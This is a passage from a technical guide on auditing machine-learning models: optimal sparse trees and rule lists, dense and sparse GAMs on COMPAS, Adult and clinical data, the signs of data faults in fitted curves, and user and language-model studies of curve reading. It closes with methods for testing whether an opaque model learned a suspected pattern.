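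unless a single leaf does better. GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the records in it. Splitting on asthma and then age can produce the same group of patients as splitting on age and then asthma, and GOSDT solves for that group only once.

For each group, the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best score. The upper bound is the score from making the group a single leaf. The lower bound counts the errors that no tree could avoid, because some records have identical features but different labels. GOSDT drops a split when its lower bound is worse than a score it can already achieve, and it finishes when the two bounds for the full dataset are equal. If the user stops it early, it reports the remaining gap between them.

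Numerical features make the search much harder, since a tree could split between any two neighbouring values. Some programs save time by ruling out splits between neighbouring records with the same label. Lin and colleagues built a dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. They recommend GOSDT for datasets with a small or medium number of features. Later methods are faster but less certain to find the best tree. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) narrows the search with guesses from a boosted-tree model. SPLIT, which Vidal and Ferry cover in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), optimizes the top of the tree and fills in the lower levels greedily.

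### How an optimal tree can miss the asthma pattern

If GOSDT minimizes plain error on the invented data, with λ = 0.01 and asthma as the only feature, its tree will not include asthma. A single leaf that predicts survival for everyone is wrong for the 1,040 patients who die, so its objective value is 0.104 + 0.01 = 0.114. Splitting on asthma does not reduce the error, because most patients survive in both groups, so the best prediction for each is still survival. The lower bound is therefore also 0.114, and the search ends immediately. CORELS would leave asthma out for the same reason. Under plain error, a condition helps only if it changes which outcome is more common in some group.

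The remedy is to change the loss. Suppose it weights a missed death ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Predicting death then gives a lower expected loss wherever the death rate is above 1/11, or 9.1%. The best tree now predicts survival for asthmatic patients and death for the others, much like the rule that alarmed the pneumonia team. GOSDT can use a weighted loss like this or optimize AUC. With CORELS, an auditor can resample the data to make the rare outcome more common. Angelino and colleagues did this with data on New York police stops, where officers found a weapon in only 3% of stops.

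The penalty also excludes rules for small groups. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list applies to at least a share λ of the records. A rule that applied to fewer could not correct enough errors to offset its penalty, so deleting it would improve the score. With λ = 0.01 and 6,907 defendants, every rule must apply to at least 70 people.

### Dense and sparse GAMs on the same data

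GAMs can also be sparse, if the fitting procedure concentrates the effect on a few features. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared a range of GAMs on ten datasets, including the standard EBM and a sparse variant they created, EBM-BF (for "best first"). They call the standard EBM dense because it spreads effects over many features. In EBM-BF, each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most.

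On a version of the COMPAS data with 6,172 defendants and six features, the models were almost equally accurate. The dense EBM and a GAM made of smooth curves called splines both had an AUC of 0.743, and the sparse variant had an AUC of 0.745. But the sparse variant showed almost no effect of race, while the other two showed a clear one. An auditor who chose the most accurate model, which was ahead by only 0.002, would have concluded that race hardly mattered.

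Chang and colleagues then compared the models' cross-entropy loss for different groups. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. They made the same comparison on Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the loss of the sparse variant, and of a dense EBM fitted without the race column, minus the loss of the original dense EBM.

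| Group | People | Sparse variant | Dense EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, all** | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% |
| **Adult, all** | 32,561 | +5.27% | +0.15% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.17% | +0.02% |
| Black | 3,124 | +5.37% | +0.98% |
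| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | +5.61% | +0.73% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.13% | +5.61% |
| Other | 271 | +19.05% | +1.04% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse GAMs can be unfair to small groups. The results for Asian defendants fit that conclusion, but the dataset included only 31 of these defendants. Each test set held 15% of the records, or about five Asian defendants, and the comparison has no error bars for individual groups. Their loss also rose only modestly, from 0.470 to 0.500, so the typical probability given to the actual outcome fell from about 63% to 61%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the sparse variant did better than the dense EBM.

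The groups in Adult are larger, but the sparse variant was worse for all of them, so only the increase beyond 5% is evidence about a particular group. Loss rose by 19% for "Other", but removing race from the dense EBM raised that group's loss by only 1%, so most of the 19% must have a cause other than a missing race effect. The study is convincing evidence that equally accurate GAMs can learn different effects for race, but its evidence that sparsity harms small groups is weaker.

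### Why sparsity can hide a pattern

The disagreement is possible because race is correlated with other features. Suppose risk depends on two standardized features as 0.5x1 + 0.3x2, and their correlation is 0.9. A best-first procedure starts with x1 and gives it a weight of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77, which includes most of the effect of x2. Adding x2 would then explain only about 3% more of the variation in risk. If the procedure stops before adding x2, the auditor sees weights of 0.77 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 0.3. If x1 is a person's postcode and x2 is race, the model appears not to use race, even though much of the postcode's weight comes from the effect of race.

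A dense model can make the opposite mistake and attribute some of the effect to x2 when only x1 matters. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to decide which model is causally correct. For a first look at the data, the dense model's mistake is safer because an auditor can investigate a suspicious race curve and dismiss it, but is unlikely to investigate a flat one.

Sparse models can still show the pattern. FLAM, a GAM that penalizes every change in a curve's height, tends to use few features, yet it showed a race effect in the COMPAS data. It also did well when Chang and colleagues replaced the real labels of six datasets with labels generated from known curves. They scored how closely each method recovered the curves, with 0 for the worst method on a dataset and 100 for the best, and took each method's lowest score across five ways of generating the labels. FLAM averaged 54, single-split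 boosted trees 52, the EBM 38, splines 35 and the best-first variant 23. Methods generally did best on labels generated by a model of their own kind. The tree-based methods sometimes produced a jump where the true curve was smooth, so an auditor who finds a jump in an EBM should check it against a direct count of the cases.

### The case for a short model

The main argument for a short model is that someone can check all of it. A judge or a probation officer could question each of the three COMPAS rules in a few minutes. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 56 curves and heat maps, many with several bends, and a reviewer has to decide which bends to examine.

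Each rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the records, so a strange rule is rarely a quirk of a few cases. For the same reason, short models are good at finding leaks. If a patient number predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly, a tree with two or three leaves will probably split on it first. When an expected condition is missing from a list that has been proven optimal, the auditor can rule out an incomplete search. The possible reasons left are the penalty, the loss and the list of candidate conditions.

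A newer compromise is FlagGAM, a GAM made of simple rules. For each numerical feature in a classification task, it keeps at most one low and one high cut-off, such as "albumin is 2.97 or less". *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.912 on Adult, between logistic regression at 0.903 and an EBM at 0.921. A missing value triggers none of the ordinary rules, but the model can add a separate rule for missingness if missingness predicts the outcome, which is useful in an audit. However, with at most two cut-offs, a feature's curve cannot show more than two jumps.

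### Inspecting many equally accurate models

Instead of trusting one short tree, an auditor can look at many. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that score almost as well as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For trees, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it as

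{ T : C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × C(T*) }

where C is the error plus the penalty per leaf, T* is the best tree, and ε is a tolerance chosen by the user. If the best tree scores 0.300 and ε is 0.05, the set includes every tree that scores 0.315 or lower.

With only ten features and trees up to four levels deep, the Rashomon set may contain more than a trillion trees. Arslan and colleagues therefore wrote SORTD, an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst, so the auditor can stop at any point and have the best ones. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the Rashomon set of rule lists. For numerical features, the result depends on which cut-offs the algorithm may use. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduced the first method to list every tree in the Rashomon set without first converting these features to yes-or-no columns, and found that coarse cut-offs can miss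 many good trees and even important features.

To check for a race effect, the auditor can compare the best tree that uses race with the best tree that does not. If both score nearly the same, an accurate model could use race or not, so the absence of race from a single tree means little and the auditor has to test the opaque model itself. If the best tree without race scores clearly worse, an accurate opaque model that receives race probably uses it, though it might find a substitute that short trees cannot express.

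The auditor should measure how much the error changes, using a loss that is sensitive to the pattern, because counting how many trees contain a feature is less informative. In the invented data, a tree that splits on asthma has an objective value of 0.124, which is 9% higher than the best tree's, so it belongs to the set when ε is 0.10. But the split changes no predictions, and a split on a column of coin flips would raise the objective by the same amount.

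Nobody can list every good GAM, because the curves can vary continuously. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2023 method that calculates the highest and lowest importance a feature could have among GAMs with nearly the best accuracy. A simpler check is to fit a dense EBM, a best-first variant and a spline model, then compare their curves for the most important features.

### Matching the model to the suspected fault

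| Suspected fault | Model to try | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, such as zero for "not measured" | EBM | Give the placeholder its own bin |
| Treatment that changed the outcome, as with asthma | EBM or logistic regression | Compare log-odds, since a tree that counts errors may miss it |
| A leaked label or record identifier | Short tree or rule list | Include every suspect column |
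| A sensitive attribute hidden behind correlated features | Dense EBM | Refit without the correlated features and see how the curve changes |
| A fault in one combination, such as one scanner at one hospital | EBM with pair terms, or a shallow tree | Add the suspect pair by hand if the ranking leaves it out |
| A pattern in a small group | Dense EBM with a column for the group | Check the number of cases and the error bars |
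| Telltale words in a text | Logistic regression on word counts | Use a penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero |

Splines are best kept for gradual trends, since in intensive-care data they smoothed over sudden dips that an EBM picked up. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular problem should start with a dense EBM, then fit a short tree with a loss suited to how common the outcome is. The EBM is more likely to show weak or scattered patterns, and the tree will show whether a few conditions account for most of the predictions.

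## Reading the fitted model for signs of bad data

A fitted GAM gives the auditor one curve per feature, and many data faults distort those curves in recognizable ways. The table lists five of these distortions and what to check first for each.

| Mark on the curve | Common cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Spike or dip at a single value | Someone filled missing entries with that value | How many records have exactly that value, and whether it is zero or the column's mean |
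| Step or dip just past a round number | Doctors or officials act at a cut-off | Whether treatment changes at the same number |
| Effect in the wrong direction | Treatment or selection changed the outcomes | Who received extra care, and who never entered the dataset |
| One feature that predicts almost perfectly | The column contains the answer | Whether staff filled in the column before or after the outcome |
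| Range with no records | A coding rule replaced ordinary values | A histogram of the raw values |

### A spike or dip at one value

Chang and colleagues predicted death among intensive-care patients using a version of the MIMIC-II dataset with 24,508 patients. One of its 17 features is the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In the EBM, the risk of death drops sharply at a PF ratio of 332. Staff usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A large group of fairly healthy patients therefore shared that value with the few who really had it.

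A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 patients have a real reading of about 332, and six of them (12%) die. Another 2,000 are assigned that value only because nobody measured them, and 100 of those (5%) die. Together, 106 of 2,050 patients die, or 5.2%. If patients with slightly higher or lower readings also die at a rate of 12%, the curve at 332 falls about 0.92 below its surroundings in log-odds, meaning the modeled odds of death are about 60% lower there.

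The spline GAM's curve could not drop that suddenly and became distorted between 300 and 600, so the model underestimated the risk for patients whose readings in that range were real. There was little sign of this in its AUC, which was 0.828 against 0.834 for the EBM.

Zero is the other common filler. In the pneumonia records, most patients have a level of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, which doctors measure partly to check the kidneys. The GAM that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 gives these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

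To check whether filled entries caused a dip, the auditor can move them into a separate bin and refit the model. If the dip at 332 disappears, the filled entries caused it.

### Dips past round numbers

In the same intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors treat patients more aggressively. Risk rises with blood pressure up to each threshold, then falls because most patients just above it receive effective care. A model with this pattern could rate a patient at 201 as safer than one at 199, which would be dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide who needs treatment.

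The explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues' tests with artificial outcomes cast doubt on it. Even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. No treatment threshold could have caused these changes, so the fitting procedure alone can produce something similar at two of the three values. Treatment records would be better evidence, because if doctors do act at 200, patients just above that pressure should have received more treatment than patients just below it.

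### Effects in the wrong direction

The 2015 model of the pneumonia records again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the last two groups, like the asthma patients, received earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or redraw both curves if an investigation confirmed this. The 1990s team had not recognized either pattern, so both are likely examples of the unnoticed faults it feared in the neural networks.

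Selection can also reverse an effect. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The model lowers the risk score by 0.04 for babies in their first two months, although newborns might be expected to be fragile. That is a bigger change than the 0.03 it adds for patients aged 90 and over. The model slightly raises the score for infants aged 3 to 15 months, and does not raise it as much again until age 45.

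This happens because the hospital counts babies born there as admitted, so any return within 30 days of going home is a readmission. Most newborns are healthy, and the hospital would not send home one that seemed at risk. The records are therefore correct, and the auditor has to decide whether births belong in a model of readmission. The effect on predictions is small, since a change of 0.04 in log-odds changes the odds by about 4%.

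The curve for outpatient visits in the same model also changes direction. A few recent visits raise the risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come in once or twice a week, so they receive regular care. A reversal like this can show that a column mixes two groups of people, even when the data has no errors.

### One feature that predicts almost perfectly

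A leaked label produces a curve much taller than the others. The single-feature curves that Caruana and colleagues plotted for pneumonia all fit on a log-odds scale from −0.4 to 1.2. On that scale, a total score of −5 means a probability of 0.7% and a score of +5 means 99.3%, so a column whose curve ran from −5 to +5 could move the prediction for a patient from almost certain survival to almost certain death. Few legitimate measurements can do that, but a column recording where the patient went after discharge could if one of its codes means that the patient died.

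Caruana and colleagues suggest several ways to rank a model's terms, and for leaks the differences between them matter:

- The drop in AUC when the term is removed can miss a leak that appears in two columns, because the second column makes up for the loss of the first.
- The AUC of the term by itself catches a duplicated leak, but may miss one that affects only a few records.
- The largest change the term makes to any patient's score can catch a leak in a rare code, though it also picks up noise.

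### Ranges with no records

In the pneumonia data, 91% of the patients have a heart rate of 0, and none has a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as 0. The model's heart-rate curve still looks sensible, because it is high from 10 to 30 and from 125 to 200 but changes little from 40 to 120, and a normal adult rate is about 60 to 100.

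The flat part of the curve therefore has no data behind it. If a hospital later connected the model to a heart monitor, a healthy reading of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no examples. An opaque model trained on these records would have the same gap, and its prediction there could be almost anything. Caruana and colleagues were unsure what risk a model should predict in that range. They recommend showing a histogram of the data with every curve, which would reveal the gap.

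### Telling an artifact from a real effect

Error bars on the age curve for pneumonia help distinguish real changes in risk from noise. The apparent drop in risk after age 100 may be noise, because there are few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide enough for the true curve to be flat. The jump at 67 has tighter error bars. Caruana and colleagues suggest it might be real, because many people at the time retired at around 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they sought care. For the less certain jump at 86, they suggest doctors may treat patients over 85 differently.

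Error bars, however, only account for chance variation. The dip at 332 in the intensive-care data is an artifact, but its error bars are probably narrow because so many patients share that value. Refitting on random subsamples has the same limitation, since every subsample contains the same filled-in entries. Refitting separately for each hospital or year is more informative. A coding rule used at one hospital should affect only that hospital's curve, while a biological effect should appear in most of the curves.

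A jump might also come from the fitting procedure. To test for this, the auditor can use Chang and colleagues' method of generating artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, refitting the model to them, and checking whether the jump reappears. If it does, the original jump is weak evidence of anything in the data.

The EBM's accuracy on the pneumonia records is little reason to believe in any one jump in its curves. Caruana and colleagues argued that the fine detail in their curves was probably genuine because a spline model, which lacked it, was less accurate. But when Chang and colleagues fitted several models to the records, the EBM had an AUC of 0.853 and the splines 0.852, compared with 0.837 for logistic regression. The extra detail made almost no difference to accuracy.

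After these checks, the auditor needs to know how the data were produced. Whoever wrote the preparation code can quickly confirm that 332 is a filled-in average. Explaining an effect that runs in the wrong direction usually takes an expert, who may also recognize a suspicious pattern as real. For example, among cancer patients, the pneumonia model predicts the highest risk for the youngest adults. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects childhood cancers that treatment had not cured by age 18, so an auditor without medical advice might have deleted a real effect.

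### How well people find the faults

People often miss these signs even when a tool plots them clearly. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a test for 11 others. In the Adult census data, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. This made predicted income spike at that age.

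Six of the participants received a GAM, and the other five received boosted trees with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction of an opaque model among the features. All eleven could explore the data and write code, and they answered questions that pointed to the relevant features. Any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a call for more testing, counted as finding the problem.

| Problem | Found by |
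|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to diagnose the model's errors | 8 of 11 |

The first four are faults in the columns, the kind an audit looks for, and participants found them only 11 times out of 44. They did much better on the last two, which required general judgment more than reading a curve. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant using the GAM noticed the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

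With so few participants, the exact rates are uncertain. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the GAM answered more questions about the plots correctly than those who saw SHAP, and found the task less demanding. But only 1.9% of all respondents could accurately say what the vertical axis of a feature's curve measured, and about two-thirds rated the model ready for use.

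Some respondents saw plots with scrambled feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the GAM. But they were no more likely than the others to voice a specific suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use.

A later experiment suggests that ready-made plots can do harm. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners the Adult data with the same false ages and duplicated education column. The control group had boosted trees with no built-in explanations, although hints supplied some code for extracting explanations. Other groups received static GAM plots, static SHAP plots, or one of two interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. People with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group,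 and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools took more mental effort and did not solve the problem.

Kaur and colleagues think that people stop looking once they have an explanation that seems good enough, and a finished plot provides one quickly. The questions covered the data and model more generally, so the 17% doesn't measure how many faults people missed. It is still a good reason not to treat a quick look through the curves as an audit.

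Experience may not be enough to prevent this. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. However, when Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested 23 data scientists with SHAP in *From Curiosity to Caution*, the 11 novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%. That gap could easily be due to chance in such a small group, but they also observed that novices studied the plots thoroughly while experts skimmed them for what they wanted to know.

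An auditor can write down the expected shape of each curve before looking at it, so that a surprise is harder to explain away. The auditor can also have a program list every large jump, every value shared by an unusual number of records, and every empty range, and then has to account for each item.

### Language models as readers

A language model can go through hundreds of curves in full, and it can supply some of the medical knowledge that an auditor may lack. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia EBM one at a time. They wrote each curve as a list of intervals, each with its height and error bounds. They asked GPT-4 to point out anything surprising, then had it combine its notes into a ranked list for the whole model.

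The list included six features. For albumin, a blood protein, GPT-4 flagged negative values, which are impossible. They could be bad records or just the lower edge of the first interval, and counting the records below zero would show which. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, GPT-4 flagged a drop in risk at very high levels and suggested sparse data or more aggressive treatment as the reason. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) reports that a clinician considered this answer accurate and potentially useful.

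But the list did not include asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain. It included heart rate because risk dropped between 170 and 200, not because records were missing between 40 and 120. GPT-4 had little chance of noticing the missing records, because the text gave no record counts. It also flagged that risk fell as systolic blood pressure rose. This is probably a false alarm, since very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients.

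GPT-4 also made a mistake when Lengerich and colleagues asked it for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It converted the height of the age curve, 0.29, to a probability and answered 57.2%. They called this correct, but it leaves out the model's baseline, which is about −2.2 in these data. Adding the baseline to the age term gives −1.9, or a risk of about 13% for a patient whose other features' contributions sum to zero.

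Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simpler tasks using 31 curves from several datasets. The model read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. It recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put nine of 50 others in that category, though most of those nine nearly fit. The older GPT-3.5 read only three of the 75 values correctly.

Lengerich and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's descriptions came from the curves or from its training data. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly described the altered curve, in which men were more likely to survive, and called the result counterintuitive. An auditor can run the same test on any language model by flipping a few curves and checking whether its descriptions change to match. This is useful because they found that GPT-3.5 made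 up surprising findings about pneumonia when it was given no model to read. Those findings involved length of stay, season and smoking, none of which is a feature of the pneumonia model.

Newer language models are much better at finding large faults, but they also report many minor ones. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. The flaw was a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an abrupt step in predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra sent invented patients to each model and reported what looked wrong in the predictions, without seeing any curves.

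GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. The three misses were all on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. Most of the flaws were large, and GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, so the result does not show how well it would find an unexpected kind of flaw. Liu and Yang also planted the flaws in the models' outputs, not in the training data.

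Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed a test against the model's average behaviour. Most of the failures were real steps that were too small to pass, and only 15% of all checkable reports described something that could not be found in the model. EBMs had the most reported problems, about 22 per run compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, because an EBM's curves consist of steps. An auditor who gives EBM curves to a language model should therefore set a minimum size for the steps it reports.

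Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for relationships that doctors would not expect. It listed 601 in the unaltered models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Of the listed relationships that also held in the training data, 33% held in the later patients, about the same as for a simple statistical search (30%). So most of the relationships it reported were noise that the models had learned.

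They recommend having a program check each reported problem before a person reads it. For a data audit, the program should also count the raw records at each suspicious value. The language model should receive those counts, the curves, and any notes on how staff coded the data and filled in missing values.

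## Testing whether the opaque model learned the same pattern

Once the opaque model is trained, the auditor can test whether it relies on a pattern that the data surrogate revealed. The table lists four tests, starting with the most direct.

| Test | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the suspect feature in real test cases | Running new inputs through the model | Another feature carries the same information, or the altered cases are impossible |
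| Score the model on a flipped-cue test set | Labelled cases in which the artifact points to the wrong answer | The flipped cases are harder for some other reason |
| Retrain the model with the pattern removed | The training data and code | The new model finds a substitute |
| Fit a mimic model and compare it with the data surrogate | The model's outputs on existing records | The mimic misses part of what the model does |

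Changing a feature and using a flipped-cue test set both examine the finished model itself, whereas retraining examines a second model and a mimic only approximates the original. But if a company that sells a risk score refuses to let outsiders run new cases, a mimic may be the only option.

### Changing the suspect feature

The auditor runs every test patient through the network twice, once with the asthma flag on and once with it off, and averages the difference in log-odds:

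effect = (1/N) Σ [ F(xi with asthma = 1) − F(xi with asthma = 0) ]

In the invented pneumonia data, the data surrogate's asthma effect is −0.85. Suppose switching on the asthma flag changes one network's output by −0.80. This lowers a patient's predicted risk of death from 11% without asthma to 5.3% with it. Nothing else about the patient has changed, so this is good evidence that the network learned nearly the whole pattern.

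Suppose that switching the asthma flag moves a second network's output by only −0.05, which lowers the same patient's risk from 11% to 10.5%. The network could still have learned the pattern from a wheezing column, if the records have one and most asthmatic patients wheeze while few others do. Switching the asthma flag doesn't change the wheezing column, so the prediction would hardly move. A real asthmatic patient would usually have both asthma and wheezing, and the network would still rate that patient as low risk.

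The auditor should therefore switch both columns together. If that changes the output by −0.82, the second network has learned the pattern as thoroughly as the first. To find columns that might stand in for asthma, the auditor can fit a small transparent model that predicts asthma from the other columns and see which ones it uses.

Plotting the change for each patient also helps, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If the flag lowers the log-odds by 0.8 for half of the patients and raises them by 0.7 for the other half, the average is also −0.05.

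The other difficulty is that altered cases may be unrealistic. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that changing pregnancy status without regard to sex means asking a model about pregnant men. Similarly, switching on the asthma flag for someone with no wheezing, inhaler or history of lung trouble creates a patient the hospital would rarely see. The network had few such examples to learn from, so its output for them could be almost anything.

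Hooker and Mentch showed the effect in a simulation where the outcome depended on only one feature, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Shuffling the second feature's values changed the predictions of random forests enough to make that feature look important. This happened because shuffling created combinations far from any training data, where the forests predicted poorly. Neural networks' predictions for such combinations varied widely from one trained network to the next. In a larger simulation, both kinds of model ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true weight.

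One remedy is to allow only realistic changes. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). They convert every feature to a common bell-shaped scale, predict the suspect feature from the others, shuffle only the part the prediction doesn't explain, and convert the result back to the original scale. In an example with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed among the real ones. For a yes-or-no flag, the auditor can estimate each patient's chance of having asthma from the other columns and switch the flag only where both answers are plausible.

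Realistic changes to one feature, however, measure only the information that it does not share with the others, as Borgonovo and colleagues note for their method. If wheezing almost determines asthma, the asthma values can barely change, and asthma may look unimportant even in a network that relies on it. Realistic changes can therefore understate a feature's role, just as unrestricted ones can exaggerate it. A reasonable compromise is to replace the whole group of related columns with the values from a real asthmatic patient of similar age and condition.

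### Scoring the model on a flipped-cue test set

In a flipped-cue test set, the suspected artifact points to the wrong answer. In SNLI's sentence pairs, "nobody" in the hypothesis usually signals a contradiction, so an auditor could write pairs in which a hypothesis containing "nobody" follows from the premise. Researchers have built a flipped-cue test for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly.

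The auditor compares the model's accuracy on these flipped cases, where the cue points the wrong way, with its accuracy on similar cases where the cue points the right way. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 ordinary cases right and 60% of 200 flipped cases. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 30 is too large to be due to chance. But the flipped cases might be harder even without the misleading cue, which the auditor can check by scoring another model that never had access to it. If that model's accuracy falls from 85% on the ordinary cases to 80% on the flipped ones, difficulty probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 points.

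If the flipped cases are real, this test can catch a substitute that the auditor has not thought of. Real asthmatic patients usually have the wheezing as well as the flag, so a network that relies on either will make the same mistakes. But the asthma pattern is one of the hardest to test this way, because the auditor would need records of asthmatic patients who did not receive the usual care, and hospitals had good reason not to withhold it.

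Testing what the opaque model learned is easier when the auditor can produce new cases. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) did this with Kitsune, a published group of neural networks that gives unusual network traffic a high anomaly score. Kitsune's test data included an attack by Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. During the attack, the network carried about six times as many packets per second as usual. Kitsune's score reached 14, while normal traffic never scored above about 6.9.

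Jacobs and colleagues suspected that Kitsune was mostly reacting to traffic volume. They kept the attack but spaced out its packets, so that a detector relying on volume would miss it. The attack's scores fell into the normal range. The change also produced some unusually high scores for harmless traffic, perhaps because Kitsune's measurements combine packets over time. Still, an attacker could apparently have avoided detection by sending packets more slowly.

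### Retraining with the pattern removed

The auditor can also retrain the opaque model after deleting the suspect column or shuffling its values across the training records. Shuffling destroys the pattern but keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the comparison fairer. The auditor runs the same test patients through the original and retrained models and compares the predictions for those with asthma. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a pattern that affects a tenth of the patients may hardly change it.

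Two networks trained on identical data will differ somewhat because training involves random choices, so it is best to train several networks with the pattern in the data and several without it. Suppose the predicted log-odds for asthmatic patients average 0.7 higher in five networks trained without the pattern than in five trained with it. If networks within each group differ by only about 0.1, removing the pattern almost certainly caused the increase.

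If there is no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the new network may have learned to use a substitute. Hooker and Mentch calculate how much this can reduce a feature's measured importance in linear models. If two standardized features have a correlation of ρ, the measured importance of either one after retraining is proportional to 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, it is 19% of what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. They found a similar effect in data on bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and tested a random forest that was already trained, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled values. Other columns, such as the season, had presumably taken its place.

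Jacobs and colleagues found an extreme case in nPrintML, a system that trains models to detect attacks from the individual bits of network packets. The model they tested had 4,480 inputs and an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of staged attacks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1.

The model relied heavily on the "time to live" field, which limits how many steps a packet can take across a network. The dataset's creators had launched the attacks from outside their network and recorded harmless traffic from inside it, so this field separated the two. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and then other prominent fields, retraining the model as they went. With only the field for optional connection settings left, the model's F1 was still 0.990.

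The dataset contained many separate giveaways, so finding the same accuracy after removing only the time-to-live field would not have shown that the original model never used it. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model's F1 averaged 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove correlated features together and retrain the model. For the pneumonia records, that would mean removing both asthma and wheezing.

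### Comparing a mimic model with the data surrogate

Tan and colleagues designed their method, Distill-and-Compare, for auditors who cannot query or retrain the opaque model. Auditors need only a set of records with each person's features, risk score and actual outcome. These do not have to be the records the company used to train its model.

1. Plot the risk score against the log-odds of the actual outcome. If the relationship is not a straight line, rescale the score until it is. The Chicago police score, for example, was nearly flat up to about 350 on its 500-point scale and then rose sharply.
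2. Fit a mimic model to the rescaled score. Tan and colleagues used a GAM with pair terms, built from small trees like an EBM.
3. Fit a data surrogate to the actual outcomes, using the same kind of model, the same features and the same records.
4. Subtract the surrogate's curve from the mimic's for each feature. A positive difference at some value means that the score assigns more risk there than the outcomes justify.
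5. Repeat the fitting on many random splits of the data to get a confidence interval at each value.

If s is the height of the mimic's curve at some value and o the height of the surrogate's, the 95% interval is

(s − o) ± 1.96 × √( Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(s, o) )

The covariance arises because both models are trained on data from the same people, so an unusual sample tends to shift both curves in the same direction.

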